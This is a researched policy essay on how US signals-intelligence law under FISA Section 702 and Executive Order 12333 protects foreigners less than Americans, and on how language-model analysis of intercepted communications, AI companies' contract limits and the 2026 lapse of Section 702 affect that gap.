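# Foreigners' legal protection when AI analyses US signals intelligence

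## How the United States collects foreigners' communications

Signals intelligence is intelligence that a state gathers by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA) does most of this work for the United States and passes part of what it collects to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Counterterrorism Center. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates these agencies and publishes yearly statistics. How much US law protects people whose messages the agencies intercept depends on whether they are "US persons", meaning US citizens, lawful permanent residents, and US companies or associations, wherever located. Anyone else is a non-US person. Non-US persons abroad receive the least protection, and they are also the agencies' main targets.

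Two legal authorities cover most US collection of foreigners' communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies obtain the communications of non-US persons abroad from US providers without individual warrants. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs collection outside FISA, mostly overseas and without court involvement. The officials who drafted both could assume that a human analyst would read or listen to any communication the agencies used. Large language models, AI systems that process and produce text, can now search, translate and summarize more messages than any staff of analysts could.

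### One email under Section 702

Suppose Ana, a Brazilian clerk at a chemical exporter in São Paulo, emails Jonas, a German customer in Berlin, from an account with a US provider. Neither has ever visited the United States. But the provider has a copy of the message, which US law can require it to hand over.

The legal process starts long before the email. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence must submit certifications each year to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), whose eleven members are federal judges designated by the Chief Justice. Each certification describes a category of foreign intelligence that the agencies want. The court has so far approved four: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the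 international drug trade. The certifications come with procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and "minimization", which limits how long agencies keep intercepted personal data, who sees it and how they share it. If the judges find that the package satisfies the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, they approve it for up to a year. They approve the program and its procedures without seeing Ana's name.

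The court sometimes refuses to approve a certification. In February 2025 it turned down the first version of the drug certification because the NSA's and CIA's search and minimization procedures did not spell out the stricter standard that FISA sets for information about US persons. The government added the language, and the court approved the amended version in April. The change added no protection for foreigners like Ana.

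An NSA analyst can then propose Ana's email address as a selector, an identifier used to choose what the agency collects. The analyst must judge that Ana is a non-US person, is probably outside the United States, and is likely to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence of a certified kind, and must write down the facts behind the choice. Ana need not have done anything wrong to meet the third condition. If traffickers buy precursors for synthetic opioids from her employer, her routine correspondence about shipments may qualify. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the intelligence agencies' guide for the public, explains that three specially trained analysts review every proposed target and that the Justice Department later reviews a record of every decision.

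Collection starts when the government directs the provider to hand over the communications of Ana's account. The provider may contest the directive before the FISC. The email to Jonas is collected too, and nobody has to make any finding about him because he is not the target. The agencies call this "incidental" collection. If Ana had used end-to-end encryption, the provider would hold only text it could not decipher. It would still have account details and connection records to hand over, as the community news site anoni.net points out in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

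**Processing** makes the raw material usable. Software decodes file formats, separates the text of a message from its metadata (who wrote to whom, and when), identifies the language and indexes the result. A person or a program also has to translate messages in languages the analyst cannot read, such as Portuguese or German.

Ana's email is then **stored** in a database of "unminimized" information, meaning no one has yet determined whether it contains foreign intelligence. It may stay there unread until the end of a fixed retention period, when the agency must delete it, whatever the nationality of sender and recipient. Only the NSA and CIA may acquire data under the drug certification. Under the other certifications, the FBI also receives some data, which covered about 3 percent of Section 702 targets in 2025.

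**A query** is a search of data that an agency already holds. An analyst might search for Ana's address, the name of a chemical or company, or Jonas's address, even though no one approved Jonas as a target. With narrow exceptions for purposes such as testing, the analyst must intend to find foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and frame the search so that it does not needlessly return other material. That standard applies equally to searches for Jonas and for Americans. However, ODNI publishes the number of search terms tied to US persons but no comparable figure for foreigners.

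If the search turns up something of value, an analyst writes a report, which may go to the President, the military or another agency. Analysts normally replace Americans' names with a phrase such as "a named US person". This masking rule does not cover foreigners such as Ana and Jonas, but Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, limits sharing regardless of nationality.

### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

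The NSA could also obtain the same email without the provider's help. Messages between Brazil and Germany cross undersea cables and foreign networks. When the agency intercepts foreigners' traffic outside the United States, FISA generally does not apply, but Executive Order 12333 does. Under the order, the Attorney General approves each agency's procedures, and no judge reviews the program or the choice of targets.

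Some collection under the order starts from selectors, much as it does under Section 702. The order also allows bulk collection, the collection of large amounts of data without identifiers that single out particular targets. Section 702 forbids bulk collection and requires an analyst to choose each target, however many there are.

The NSA system SOMALGET is the clearest public example of what bulk collection can involve. In May 2014 The Intercept, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency was using it to record nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keep the audio for up to 30 days. The Bahamian government had not consented. The NSA appeared to have used access that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had obtained for lawful wiretaps. It hoped to find drug traffickers and people smugglers, among others, but the system recorded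 calls without first selecting targets, which let analysts go back later to the calls that turned out to matter.

Two months earlier The Washington Post had described a related system that recorded every call in another country, which the paper did not name. Its analysts listened to a fraction of 1 percent of the calls but still sent millions of clips a month for longer storage. These accounts rest on leaked documents from 2013 or before, so they are poor evidence of what the NSA does now, but they are good evidence that it could record nearly everyone's calls in a country while people listened to very few of them.

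### How many people

ODNI estimates that the Section 702 program had 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20 percent from 291,824 in 2024 and almost four times its 2015 figure of 94,368. The total was 129,080 in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, and 268,590 in 2023. Except in 2020, probably because of the pandemic, it has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it.

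The estimate of 349,823 targets is not an exact count of people, because a target can be a group, and the agencies count one person as two targets when they don't know that two addresses belong to the same person. These problems affect the figure much less than the omission of Jonas and everyone else who merely corresponds with a target. When The Washington Post examined a large cache of intercepted conversations from Snowden in 2014, it found that nine in ten of the account holders were not the intended targets. One old cache doesn't justify multiplying 349,823 by ten, but the number of foreigners whose messages the program collects must be well above the number it targets.

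Unlike Section 702, ordinary FISA surveillance requires a judge to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had an estimated 606 targets in 2025, 557 of them non-US persons. The agencies targeted more than 600 foreigners under Section 702 for every one whom a judge considered individually.

There is no comparable figure for Executive Order 12333. ODNI's statistics cover FISA, the sharing of information about US persons, and national security letters, which are a kind of administrative demand for records. They do not count targets under the order, and such a count would mean little for bulk collection anyway.

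The agencies rely heavily on Section 702. They report in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* that more than 60 percent of articles in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and 24 percent of NSA intelligence reports contained information from the program in 2025. The agencies released these figures while asking Congress to renew the law, and an article that contains such information might have reached the same conclusion without it. Even so, given these figures, the government seems unlikely to give up the program willingly.

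### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, which a 2024 law set at 20 April 2026 and Congress later postponed to 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the statute lapsed the next day. The extension failed partly because Democratic support collapsed after President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

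Collection did not stop on 12 June, so nothing changed for Ana and Jonas. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, any order, authorization or directive already in force continues until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and their aides have said that the FISC approved a one-year authorization in March 2026, though the government had not published the order by late June. The authorization runs until 17 March 2027. Providers must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits, and the court keeps its oversight powers.

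The debate over renewing the program has mostly concerned Americans rather than foreigners. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, want to renew it before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden and a coalition of civil liberties groups oppose renewal without reforms, chiefly a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Senate bill S. 3893 includes such a requirement, but according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, searches for the data of users outside the United States would still need no warrant. The bill might help these users more by narrowing the definition of the companies that the government can compel to assist.

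Supporters of renewing Section 702 have looked to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 12 November more than 25 groups urged Congress to keep Section 702 out of the bill, and the question was still open on 18 November. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in its 8 December text, has nine divisions. None is named for FISA, but the yearly intelligence authorization or the division headed "Other Matters" could contain an extension.

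If Congress lets the authorization expire in March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target. That would do more for Ana than any of the reform bills, since the shipments a clerk handles do not obviously make her an agent of a foreign power. But the protection might not last. According to the Congressional Research Service, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June to have the agencies identify other ways to collect intelligence on the same people and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Under such an order, foreigners could lose even the court's yearly review of the program.

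### The argument about AI

None of this law changed when language models became good at reading. An argument about what changed all the same runs as follows:

1. Foreigners abroad have weaker legal protection from US signals intelligence than Americans have.
2. Much of their practical protection came from the shortage of analysts.
3. AI removes that shortage.
4. The existing safeguards do not replace the protection that the shortage gave.

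If all four premises hold, foreigners lose privacy without any legislature or court deciding that they should.

The case for the first premise is already strong. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews surveillance programs, not the individual foreigners in them. The warrant proposals would not cover foreigners, and no judge reviews collection under Executive Order 12333. It is harder to determine how wide the gap in protection is and whether a state owes foreigners anything better.

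The second premise needs qualifying. Scarce attention probably did little to protect Ana, because three analysts had picked her out and somebody presumably meant to read her mail. It did a good deal to protect Jonas and callers in the Bahamas, whose words sat in a database that nobody had time to go through. That protection was weak, because no one had promised it, no one could enforce it, and a change of priorities could end it for any one person overnight. Anyone who thinks the recording itself is wrong will also deny that people kept their privacy when nobody listened, and will see AI as worsening a harm the agencies had already done.

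The third premise is open to two objections. Models make mistakes, so someone must still check a finding before acting on it, and the bottleneck may move from reading to checking. The shortage also never put a firm ceiling on the program, since the number of targets almost quadrupled while people reviewed each one. But checking a short list of flagged messages takes far less labor than reading all the messages the model searched, and those messages mostly involve people like Jonas.

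Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Limits on how much an agency may search or keep can make up for lost obscurity, however easy searching becomes. Requiring only that an analyst have a good reason for each search may do much less when a model can generate a reason to search every message in the database.

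## Who counts as a "US person" and what depends on it

FISA, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, defines a US person as a citizen, a foreigner with lawful permanent residence (a green card), a corporation incorporated in the United States, or an unincorporated association with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents. A corporation or association does not qualify if it is part of a foreign government, a faction of a foreign nation, or a body that a foreign government openly acknowledges it controls.

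The test is legal status, so other ties to the country count for little. A woman who left Chicago for Munich as a baby and speaks no English is a US person if she has a US passport. A man whose parents brought him to Chicago without papers when he was two is not a US person, even after living there for forty years, and neither is an engineer on a work visa. If Ana's employer incorporates a subsidiary in Texas, the subsidiary becomes a US person, but Ana does not, even if she writes its invoices.

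Analysts usually have an email address rather than proof of nationality, so the agencies rely on presumptions. Unless evidence shows otherwise, the NSA's published minimization rules have long treated a person known to be in the United States as a US person and a person abroad as a foreigner. These presumptions can protect a foreigner in Chicago and exclude an American in Munich. Executive Order 12333's own definition of a US person includes a permanent resident only if the agency concerned knows of that status.

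### What the status changes

US person status affects what counts as foreign intelligence. Information about a foreign country or power qualifies if it "relates to" the defense of the United States or the conduct of its foreign affairs. If the information concerns a US person, it must be *necessary* to those ends. In 2025 the FISC found that the drug certification lacked this stricter standard. Many facts relate to the conduct of US foreign affairs, perhaps including a Brazilian chemical exporter's order book, but far fewer are necessary to it. FISA's definition of minimization also covers only information about US persons.

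A judge can also approve an ordinary FISA wiretap on a foreigner more easily, because the definition of an "agent of a foreign power" is looser for foreigners. Americans generally meet it only through knowing acts such as spying, sabotage or preparing terrorism for a foreign power. A foreigner can meet it by working in the United States as an employee of a foreign government, even as a consulate receptionist. Orders targeting individual foreigners can initially last 120 days, compared with 90 for Americans.

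Protection also depends on location. A South Korean student in Boston is a non-US person, but Section 702 excludes anyone in the United States, so the government needs an individual court order to wiretap her there. When she flies home to Seoul for the summer, an analyst who expects her account to yield foreign intelligence can propose her address as a selector, on the same terms as Ana's, and no judge will consider her case.

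Even in Boston, the student's protection is incomplete. *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (Liu, 2023) explains that FISA's definition of electronic surveillance generally requires either the target or the interception to be in the United States. But the part of the definition based on the target's location protects only known US persons. If the NSA intercepts the student's calls to her parents on a cable in the Pacific, FISA generally does not apply.

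An American in Paris has the opposite problem, because she is a US person but is outside the United States. Before 2008, an agency did not need a judge's approval to intercept her messages overseas. Executive Order 12333 required only that the Attorney General find probable cause that she was an agent of a foreign power. The 2008 law that created Section 702 also created Section 704, which barred agencies from targeting Americans abroad without an order from the FISC. But Congress gave the whole title one expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Sections 703 to 705 lapsed with Section 702 on 12 June 2026. Orders already in force continue. For new interception overseas, she appears to be back under the pre-2008 rules, while the program aimed at Ana and Jonas continues.

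Limits on searching stored data depend only on whether the search concerns a US person. Under the rules Liu described in 2023, the NSA's lawyers must generally approve any search of the content of Section 702 data for a US person's name or address, based on written facts. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also require written facts, and each agency keeps a record of every US-person search term for at least five years. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval steps for such searches into law. A search for the Korean student's name has to meet only the general standard, even though she lives in Boston.

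Access to the complaints process depends mainly on where a person lives. It serves people in "qualifying states", which the Attorney General designates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022). These include the European Union but not Brazil.

| Person | US person? | Can agencies target them without an individual court order? | Do special limits apply to searches for their name? | Can they complain? |
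|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-card holder in the United States | Yes | No | Yes | Generally not through the 2022 process; can sue, but must show surveillance that the agencies keep secret |
| Foreign student in Boston | No | Not inside the United States; yes once she goes home | No | Generally not through the 2022 process; can sue, with the same difficulty |
| American in Paris | Yes | Apparently yes since June 2026, if the interception is overseas and the Attorney General finds probable cause | Yes | Probably, as a resident of the EU |
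| Jonas, a German in Berlin | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana, a Brazilian in São Paulo | No | Yes | No | No |

Ana has the least protection. Jonas differs from her only in the last column, because he can file a complaint, though how much it can achieve is a separate question. The states that qualify for this right are essentially the EU and a few of its neighbors, including the United Kingdom, so roughly nine in ten of the world's people are in Ana's position.

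### The constitutional basis

Congress could give Ana the same protection as a green-card holder, but the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution does not require it to. The main case on searches arose from a drug investigation.

René Martín Verdugo-Urquidez was a Mexican citizen whom the US Drug Enforcement Administration suspected of leading a smuggling organization. In January 1986 Mexican police arrested him and handed him to US marshals at the California border. American agents, working with Mexican police, then searched his homes in Mexicali and San Felipe without a US warrant and took documents prosecutors wanted to use at trial. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the search did not violate the Fourth Amendment.

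Chief Justice William Rehnquist noted that the Fourth Amendment protects "the people", while the Fifth, which guarantees due process, protects any "person". He took "the people" to mean members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country. A few days in American custody did not give Verdugo-Urquidez that connection, because he had not come voluntarily.

Rehnquist's reading had less support than the 6–3 vote suggests. Justice Anthony Kennedy gave the opinion its fifth vote, but wrote separately that he put no weight on the phrase "the people". He reasoned that a warrant would be impractical in Mexico, where an American magistrate has no authority. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that if the government holds a foreigner abroad to American criminal law, it owes him the protection of the Constitution in return.

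Kennedy's reason fits Ana's case badly, because her email is on an American company's servers and an American judge could easily grant or refuse an order for the company to hand it over. But the courts that have considered Section 702 reasoned differently. According to Liu, the federal appeals courts for the Second, Ninth and Tenth Circuits have all held that a foreign target abroad without substantial connections to the United States has no Fourth Amendment protection, even when the collection happens on American soil. The Ninth Circuit wrote that "what matters here is the location of the target". All three cases came from criminal defendants living in the United States who objected to the use of their own intercepted messages, so the courts decided the position of people like Ana without hearing from any of them.

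The Supreme Court stated the principle more broadly in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), a case unrelated to surveillance. Congress had required groups that took US money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had ruled in 2013 that imposing this condition on American groups violated the First Amendment, but in 2020 it held, five to three, that the government could impose it on their legally separate foreign affiliates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh treated it as long settled that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, though he allowed for exceptions in places under American control. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, denied that the Court had ever adopted so absolute a rule, citing *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), in which the Court let foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay challenge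 their detention.

The difference between the two rulings could matter to a foreigner with American ties. Suppose Ana had spent four years at a university in Texas. She could at least argue under *Verdugo-Urquidez* that she had a sufficient connection to the country, but Kavanaugh's rule would rule out that argument because she is a foreign citizen in São Paulo. A later court might confine the rule to cases about speech and funding, though nothing in its wording supports that limit. Foreigners abroad currently have only the protection that Congress and the President choose to give them. American constitutional law does not settle whether a state owes them more.

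### Searches on people who want to visit

In April 2024 Congress used that freedom to add a kind of search that applies only to foreigners. The law renewing Section 702 required the government to write its search procedures so that agencies could vet all non-US persons whose travel to the United States it was processing.

Normally an analyst needs a specific factual basis for expecting a search to find foreign intelligence. For a foreigner planning to visit the United States, the wish to travel is in effect enough. If Jonas plans a holiday in Florida, an agency may search the Section 702 database for him and find his emails to Ana. A green-card holder coming home from a holiday is exempt, as is an American in Paris.

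The case for vetting is fairly strong, since a state has an obvious interest in knowing whom it admits and the searches cover only data the agencies already hold. The burden falls on people like Jonas, who are in the database because of whom they wrote to. If an official misreads an email and refuses a traveler entry, the traveler is unlikely to learn why.

The United States processes millions of foreign visitors a year, too many for analysts to study everything that searches on them might return. A language model could summarize the results for each traveler, so vetting is one of the areas where the shortage of analysts protected foreigners most and where AI could make the most difference. The vetting provision lapsed with the rest of Section 702, but the whole program, including vetting, can continue until March 2027.

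### The warrant that reformers want

The reforms that Congress has debated in 2026 draw the same distinction. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, wants the FBI to need a warrant before it can look at communications collected from Americans. The White House wanted a "clean" renewal without changes, according to Malay Mail (2026). In the weeks before the June lapse, Congress seemed to be moving toward a three-year extension with moderate reforms, but that compromise did not include a warrant requirement, according to WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*.

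Suppose an American chemist in Houston corresponds with Ana. Senate bill S. 3893 would require a warrant for searches using US-person terms, so an FBI agent would need a warrant to search for the chemist's name. The agent could search for Ana's name without one and might find the same emails. Some reformers would close this gap by protecting the chemist's messages however the agent found them. Ana's messages to Jonas would stay open to search under either rule.

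The courts have moved in the same direction. One of the three appeals rulings concerned Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian with a green card who lived in Brooklyn. When his case returned to the district court, the judge held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching Section 702 data for his communications. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* dates the ruling to February 2025. Hasbajrami was a foreign national, but unlike Jonas, he could make this argument because he lived in the United States.

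The reformers' prospects have improved since the midterm elections. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, expects the new Congress to pass a very different Section 702 (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. If they are right, Americans may well gain a warrant rule in 2027, but foreigners would gain little unless Congress also limited targeting or collection.

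### The limits that AI companies sought

In early 2026 two AI companies argued publicly with the Pentagon about how the US government could use their models, and they too were mainly concerned with Americans. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

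The company's chief executive explained the surveillance limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February, writing that "using these systems for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values" (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company supported "the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" and that national security agencies were already using Claude for purposes including intelligence analysis.

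Amodei's argument for the limit doesn't depend on nationality. He warned that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. A model could do the same with Jonas's emails and phone records. Amodei might reply that domestic surveillance is a greater danger to democracy because voters must be able to organize against their government. That is a serious reason to put domestic surveillance first, but it doesn't show that mass surveillance of foreigners is harmless.

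The talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported on 28 February. OpenAI had reached its own agreement the day before. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes a clause against "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". After criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March that forbids intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The word "nationals" adds people such as American Samoans, who are nationals but not citizens. The new terms also forbid deliberately tracking US persons through commercially acquired data.

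Anthropic's term was "domestic", which could include the student in Boston because she lives in the United States. OpenAI's contract refers to US persons and nationals, and she is neither. Ana and Jonas fall outside both limits.

OpenAI's contract also requires any handling of private information for intelligence purposes to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, among other rules. This adds little for foreigners abroad, because those rules give them little protection. The quoted list omits Executive Order 14086, whose safeguards apply regardless of nationality, but the contract's general promise to follow applicable law should cover it.

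Another term may help foreigners more. According to OpenAI, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. If the department keeps to that, OpenAI's models will not read Ana's mail for the NSA under this contract. But the department can seek a new agreement, and the term does not bind the CIA or the FBI, which are outside the department. The Intercept (2026) reported on 8 March that OpenAI's muddled messaging had raised further questions about how far the company would go for the government.

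Reaction to the contract also centered on Americans. Tech Policy Press, for example, asked what a ban on "intentional" surveillance means for Americans whose data agencies collect incidentally. An exception was *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* by Irion (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam. When she wrote it on 11 March, the department had already cancelled its use of Claude and turned to OpenAI. She doubted that contract terms would restrain the military even where they applied, and argued for binding international rules instead. She also thought the EU should insist on the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have.

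Irion's skepticism about contracts is reasonable, since outsiders cannot see how an agency uses a model on a classified network. Still, OpenAI kept control of its safety systems and planned to involve its own cleared staff, which gave it some ability to notice a breach. It had no comparable limit to enforce for foreigners.

### How well protected Americans are in practice

A critic of Section 702 could object that this overstates Americans' legal protection. The agencies collect Americans' messages whenever those Americans write to a target, and the FBI then searches for the messages without showing a judge probable cause. The FBI estimated that it made fewer than 3,394,053 searches using US-person terms between December 2020 and November 2021. It reported 119,383 for 2022 and 7,413 for 2025, but it changed its counting method in between, so the actual fall was smaller.

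Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number might be much higher than even the recent figure. The rules have also failed in individual cases. From 2018 the FBI needed a court order for certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. Liu reports that it obtained none in 2021, although reviewers found four cases that appeared to require one.

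This objection makes the gap much smaller for Americans who write to foreigners. The Houston chemist's emails to Ana are in the same database as Jonas's, and the chemist had no more say than Jonas in whether they were collected.

It does much less to narrow the gap in targeting. In 2025 the government had to satisfy a judge about each of the estimated 49 US persons it targeted under ordinary FISA surveillance, but about none of the foreigners it targeted under Section 702. Americans are less protected in searches than in targeting, but that weakness is easier to expose than it is for foreigners, because the law requires agencies to record searches for Americans. Goitein can therefore criticize the FBI's count as incomplete, while no count of searches on Jonas is published.

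## Whether a state owes privacy to foreigners abroad

People are more willing to let their government monitor foreigners than fellow citizens. *We Only Spy on Foreigners* (Lubin, 2018) cites a survey of about fifteen thousand people in thirteen countries, published by Amnesty International in 2015, in which 45 percent favored their government monitoring foreign nationals and 26 percent favored it monitoring citizens. Among Americans the figures were 50 and 20 percent. Lawyers disagree about whether this preference rests on anything better than prejudice.

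The current debate began in late 2013, after Snowden's leaks. David Cole, an American law professor, argued in Just Security's *We Are All Foreigners* that privacy is a human right and that Americans should not dismiss other people's. Orin Kerr, another law professor, defended the traditional American view. Neither wanted to end spying. Cole accepted that governments watch one another's agents, but objected to collecting ordinary people's messages on almost no suspicion.

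### Consent and democracy

Kerr (2013) argued in *A Reply to David Cole on Rights of Foreigners Abroad* that governments are legitimate because the governed consent to them, and that this consent creates rights and duties between a government and its citizens, along with anyone on its territory. Cole had asked whether Americans would be satisfied to let France collect all their communications merely because they were neither French nor living in France. Kerr replied that the question makes no sense on his view, because Americans have no rights against the French government.

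Milanovic (2015), in *Human Rights Treaties and Foreign Surveillance*, replies that a government can be accountable to its own citizens and still owe something to everyone else. He also thinks that Americans apply the consent theory inconsistently. Nearly all of them accept that tourists in New York and migrants who crossed the border unlawfully have constitutional rights, though neither group has joined any social contract. Kerr could reasonably answer that territory matters because a government can tax, arrest and deport the people on it. But that argument rests on power rather than consent, and it raises the question of how much power a state has over people elsewhere.

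Protecting democracy is a better reason to treat citizens specially. A government that reads the mail of its opponents and of journalists can use what it learns to stay in power. In *The Important, Justifiable, and Constrained Role of Nationality in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Swire, Woo and Desai give Watergate as the American example and Russia, Turkey and Venezuela as recent ones. Surveillance of people outside the political community does not carry the same risk. They conclude that a state may protect its own people somewhat more strictly, as long as everyone has baseline protections such as effective judicial review. They defend the American rules, but under Executive Order 12333 no judge reviews the interception of foreigners' messages, which is hard to reconcile with that condition.

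Milanovic had already answered a similar argument from the group that reviewed US surveillance for President Barack Obama in 2013, which included Swire. An American who has lived in France for thirty years without voting gets more protection than her French neighbor, although she takes no more part in American self-government. The legal line therefore matches its justification only loosely, as most do. A bigger difficulty is that surveillance can damage democracy in other countries. If the NSA read a Brazilian opposition party's mail, Brazilians would bear the risk and could not vote out the officials responsible.

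### Spying as a mutual practice

Nearly every state that can spy on foreigners does so. In *Statement to the Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, submitted to the US body that reviews surveillance programs, Posner (2014) argued that Americans who dislike being spied on should want their government to limit its spying on foreigners only in exchange for similar limits by other countries. If the United States limited its spying unilaterally, other countries would gain nothing by limiting theirs. He doubted that even a reciprocal agreement would serve American interests, since the United States is very likely better at spying than any other country, and he saw no reason to extend privacy protection to North Koreans or Iranians.

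Cole thought the American lead would not last. Everyone is a foreigner to every state but their own, he argued, so Americans will want common rules once other agencies catch up. His *We Are All Foreign Nationals*, in Just Security, added that allies could get around each other's laws. If Congress restrained the NSA, its British counterpart, GCHQ, could collect Americans' messages and hand them over. Executive Order 12333 forbids US agencies to ask others to do what it bars them from doing themselves, but a partner may still share information unasked. Similarly, German limits on spying on Germans protect Jonas less if the NSA can collect his mail and pass it to Berlin.

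*Should U.S. Law Protect the Privacy of Foreigners Abroad?* (Kerr, 2013), Kerr's first response to Cole, rightly treats how US law should protect Americans' international messages and what it owes foreigners as separate questions. The danger that allies will swap intelligence on each other's citizens gives Americans a selfish reason to care about foreigners' privacy, but that reason would disappear if the allies promised not to spy on each other's citizens. Ana would gain nothing from such a promise unless Brazil were strong enough to get one. Access to the US complaints process, which Jonas has and Ana lacks, already follows a similar pattern. Milanovic therefore grounds the right to privacy in the equal dignity of individuals, whatever their governments have negotiated.

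Cole also warned that resentment abroad would reduce cooperation with the United States. Kerr wanted evidence that the harm outweighed the benefit, and Posner could find no significant retaliation by March 2014. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, said in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Faculty Q&A* that forecasts of US cloud companies' possible losses by 2016 ranged from $22 billion to $180 billion. The forecasts gave the companies reason to worry, but the range is too wide to settle whether the spying was worth it.

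### Threats from abroad

Security gives states two further reasons to collect more widely abroad. Swire and colleagues place situations on a scale from domestic policing to armed conflict and argue that the rules may loosen as relations become more hostile. States also need intelligence on foreign powers. When Russia was about to annex Crimea in 2014, for example, the United States needed to know what Russian forces would do, and afterwards whether sanctions were working.

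Milanovic objects that foreigners as a class are no more dangerous than citizens. British nationals carried out the London bombings of 2005. The year before, Britain's highest court had ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, partly because the policy irrationally singled out foreigners. His objection and the argument from hostility between states can both be right, because they are about different people. Such hostility justifies watching a Russian officer in Crimea, but mainly because of his role and location, and Ana's being Brazilian gives no comparable reason to watch her.

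Lubin rejects the idea that foreigners have no right to privacy, but he thinks practical differences justify looser rules for surveillance abroad. Police who suspect a man in Birmingham can question his neighbors, demand his bank records, watch his house and arrest him. As the British government told the European Court of Human Rights, it lacks those powers over a person in Cairo. Interception is one of the few tools left, and it takes years of preparation that an agency cannot repeat for each suspect.

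The shortage of other ways to investigate people abroad seems the best case for a distinction, though it supports one based on location rather than nationality, since an American in Cairo is as hard to question as an Egyptian there. It also fits the interception of foreign cables better than Section 702, under which an American company hands over Ana's email. Language models don't change what the police can do in Cairo, but this shortage is a better reason to collect a message than to analyze everyone whose messages were collected with it.

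### Harm to a person who never finds out

Posner claimed that intercepting a foreigner's email usually does no harm. He gave the example of a keyword search that wrongly flags a foreigner's email to a lover or a doctor. An analyst reads it, sees no threat and deletes it, and the writer never finds out. Posner compared this to a police officer overhearing a conversation on a bus. He added that the US government could misuse what it learned against Americans but not against foreigners, because it almost never has coercive power over foreigners, whose own governments protect them.

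Lubin argues that secret surveillance still wrongs people, just as a man who peers through a bedroom window wrongs the people inside even if they never notice him. He also thinks the bus comparison fails, since mass surveillance amounts to posting an officer on every bus in someone else's country. He concedes that abuse at home usually does greater immediate harm. But foreigners travel, own property abroad and fall in love across borders, and agencies share what they learn with other governments. The United States can also hurt people from a distance. An article on Just Security points to sanctions lists, which can freeze a person's assets and block travel. It also cites a report that the NSA had gathered records of visits to pornographic websites as part of a proposed plan to discredit people it believed were radicalizing others.

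AI weakens Posner's example more than his general claim. The email in his example does no harm because reading it is a rare mistake, and the analyst deletes it without knowing who wrote it. A language model could read every message in a database, connect the addresses to names and keep a summary of each person. If the rules allowed that, an official deciding whether Jonas may visit Florida could learn about his illness and his affair, even without the power to arrest him in Berlin. Posner's view that foreigners are safe from a US agency was partly a prediction that it would examine few of them closely.

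Someone who agrees with Posner could reply that AI may protect privacy. Software that scans an email, finds nothing and keeps nothing is arguably less intrusive than an analyst who reads it, and better software would flag fewer love letters by mistake. This reply is sound only if the system discards its findings about innocent people, because a stored summary could matter years later.

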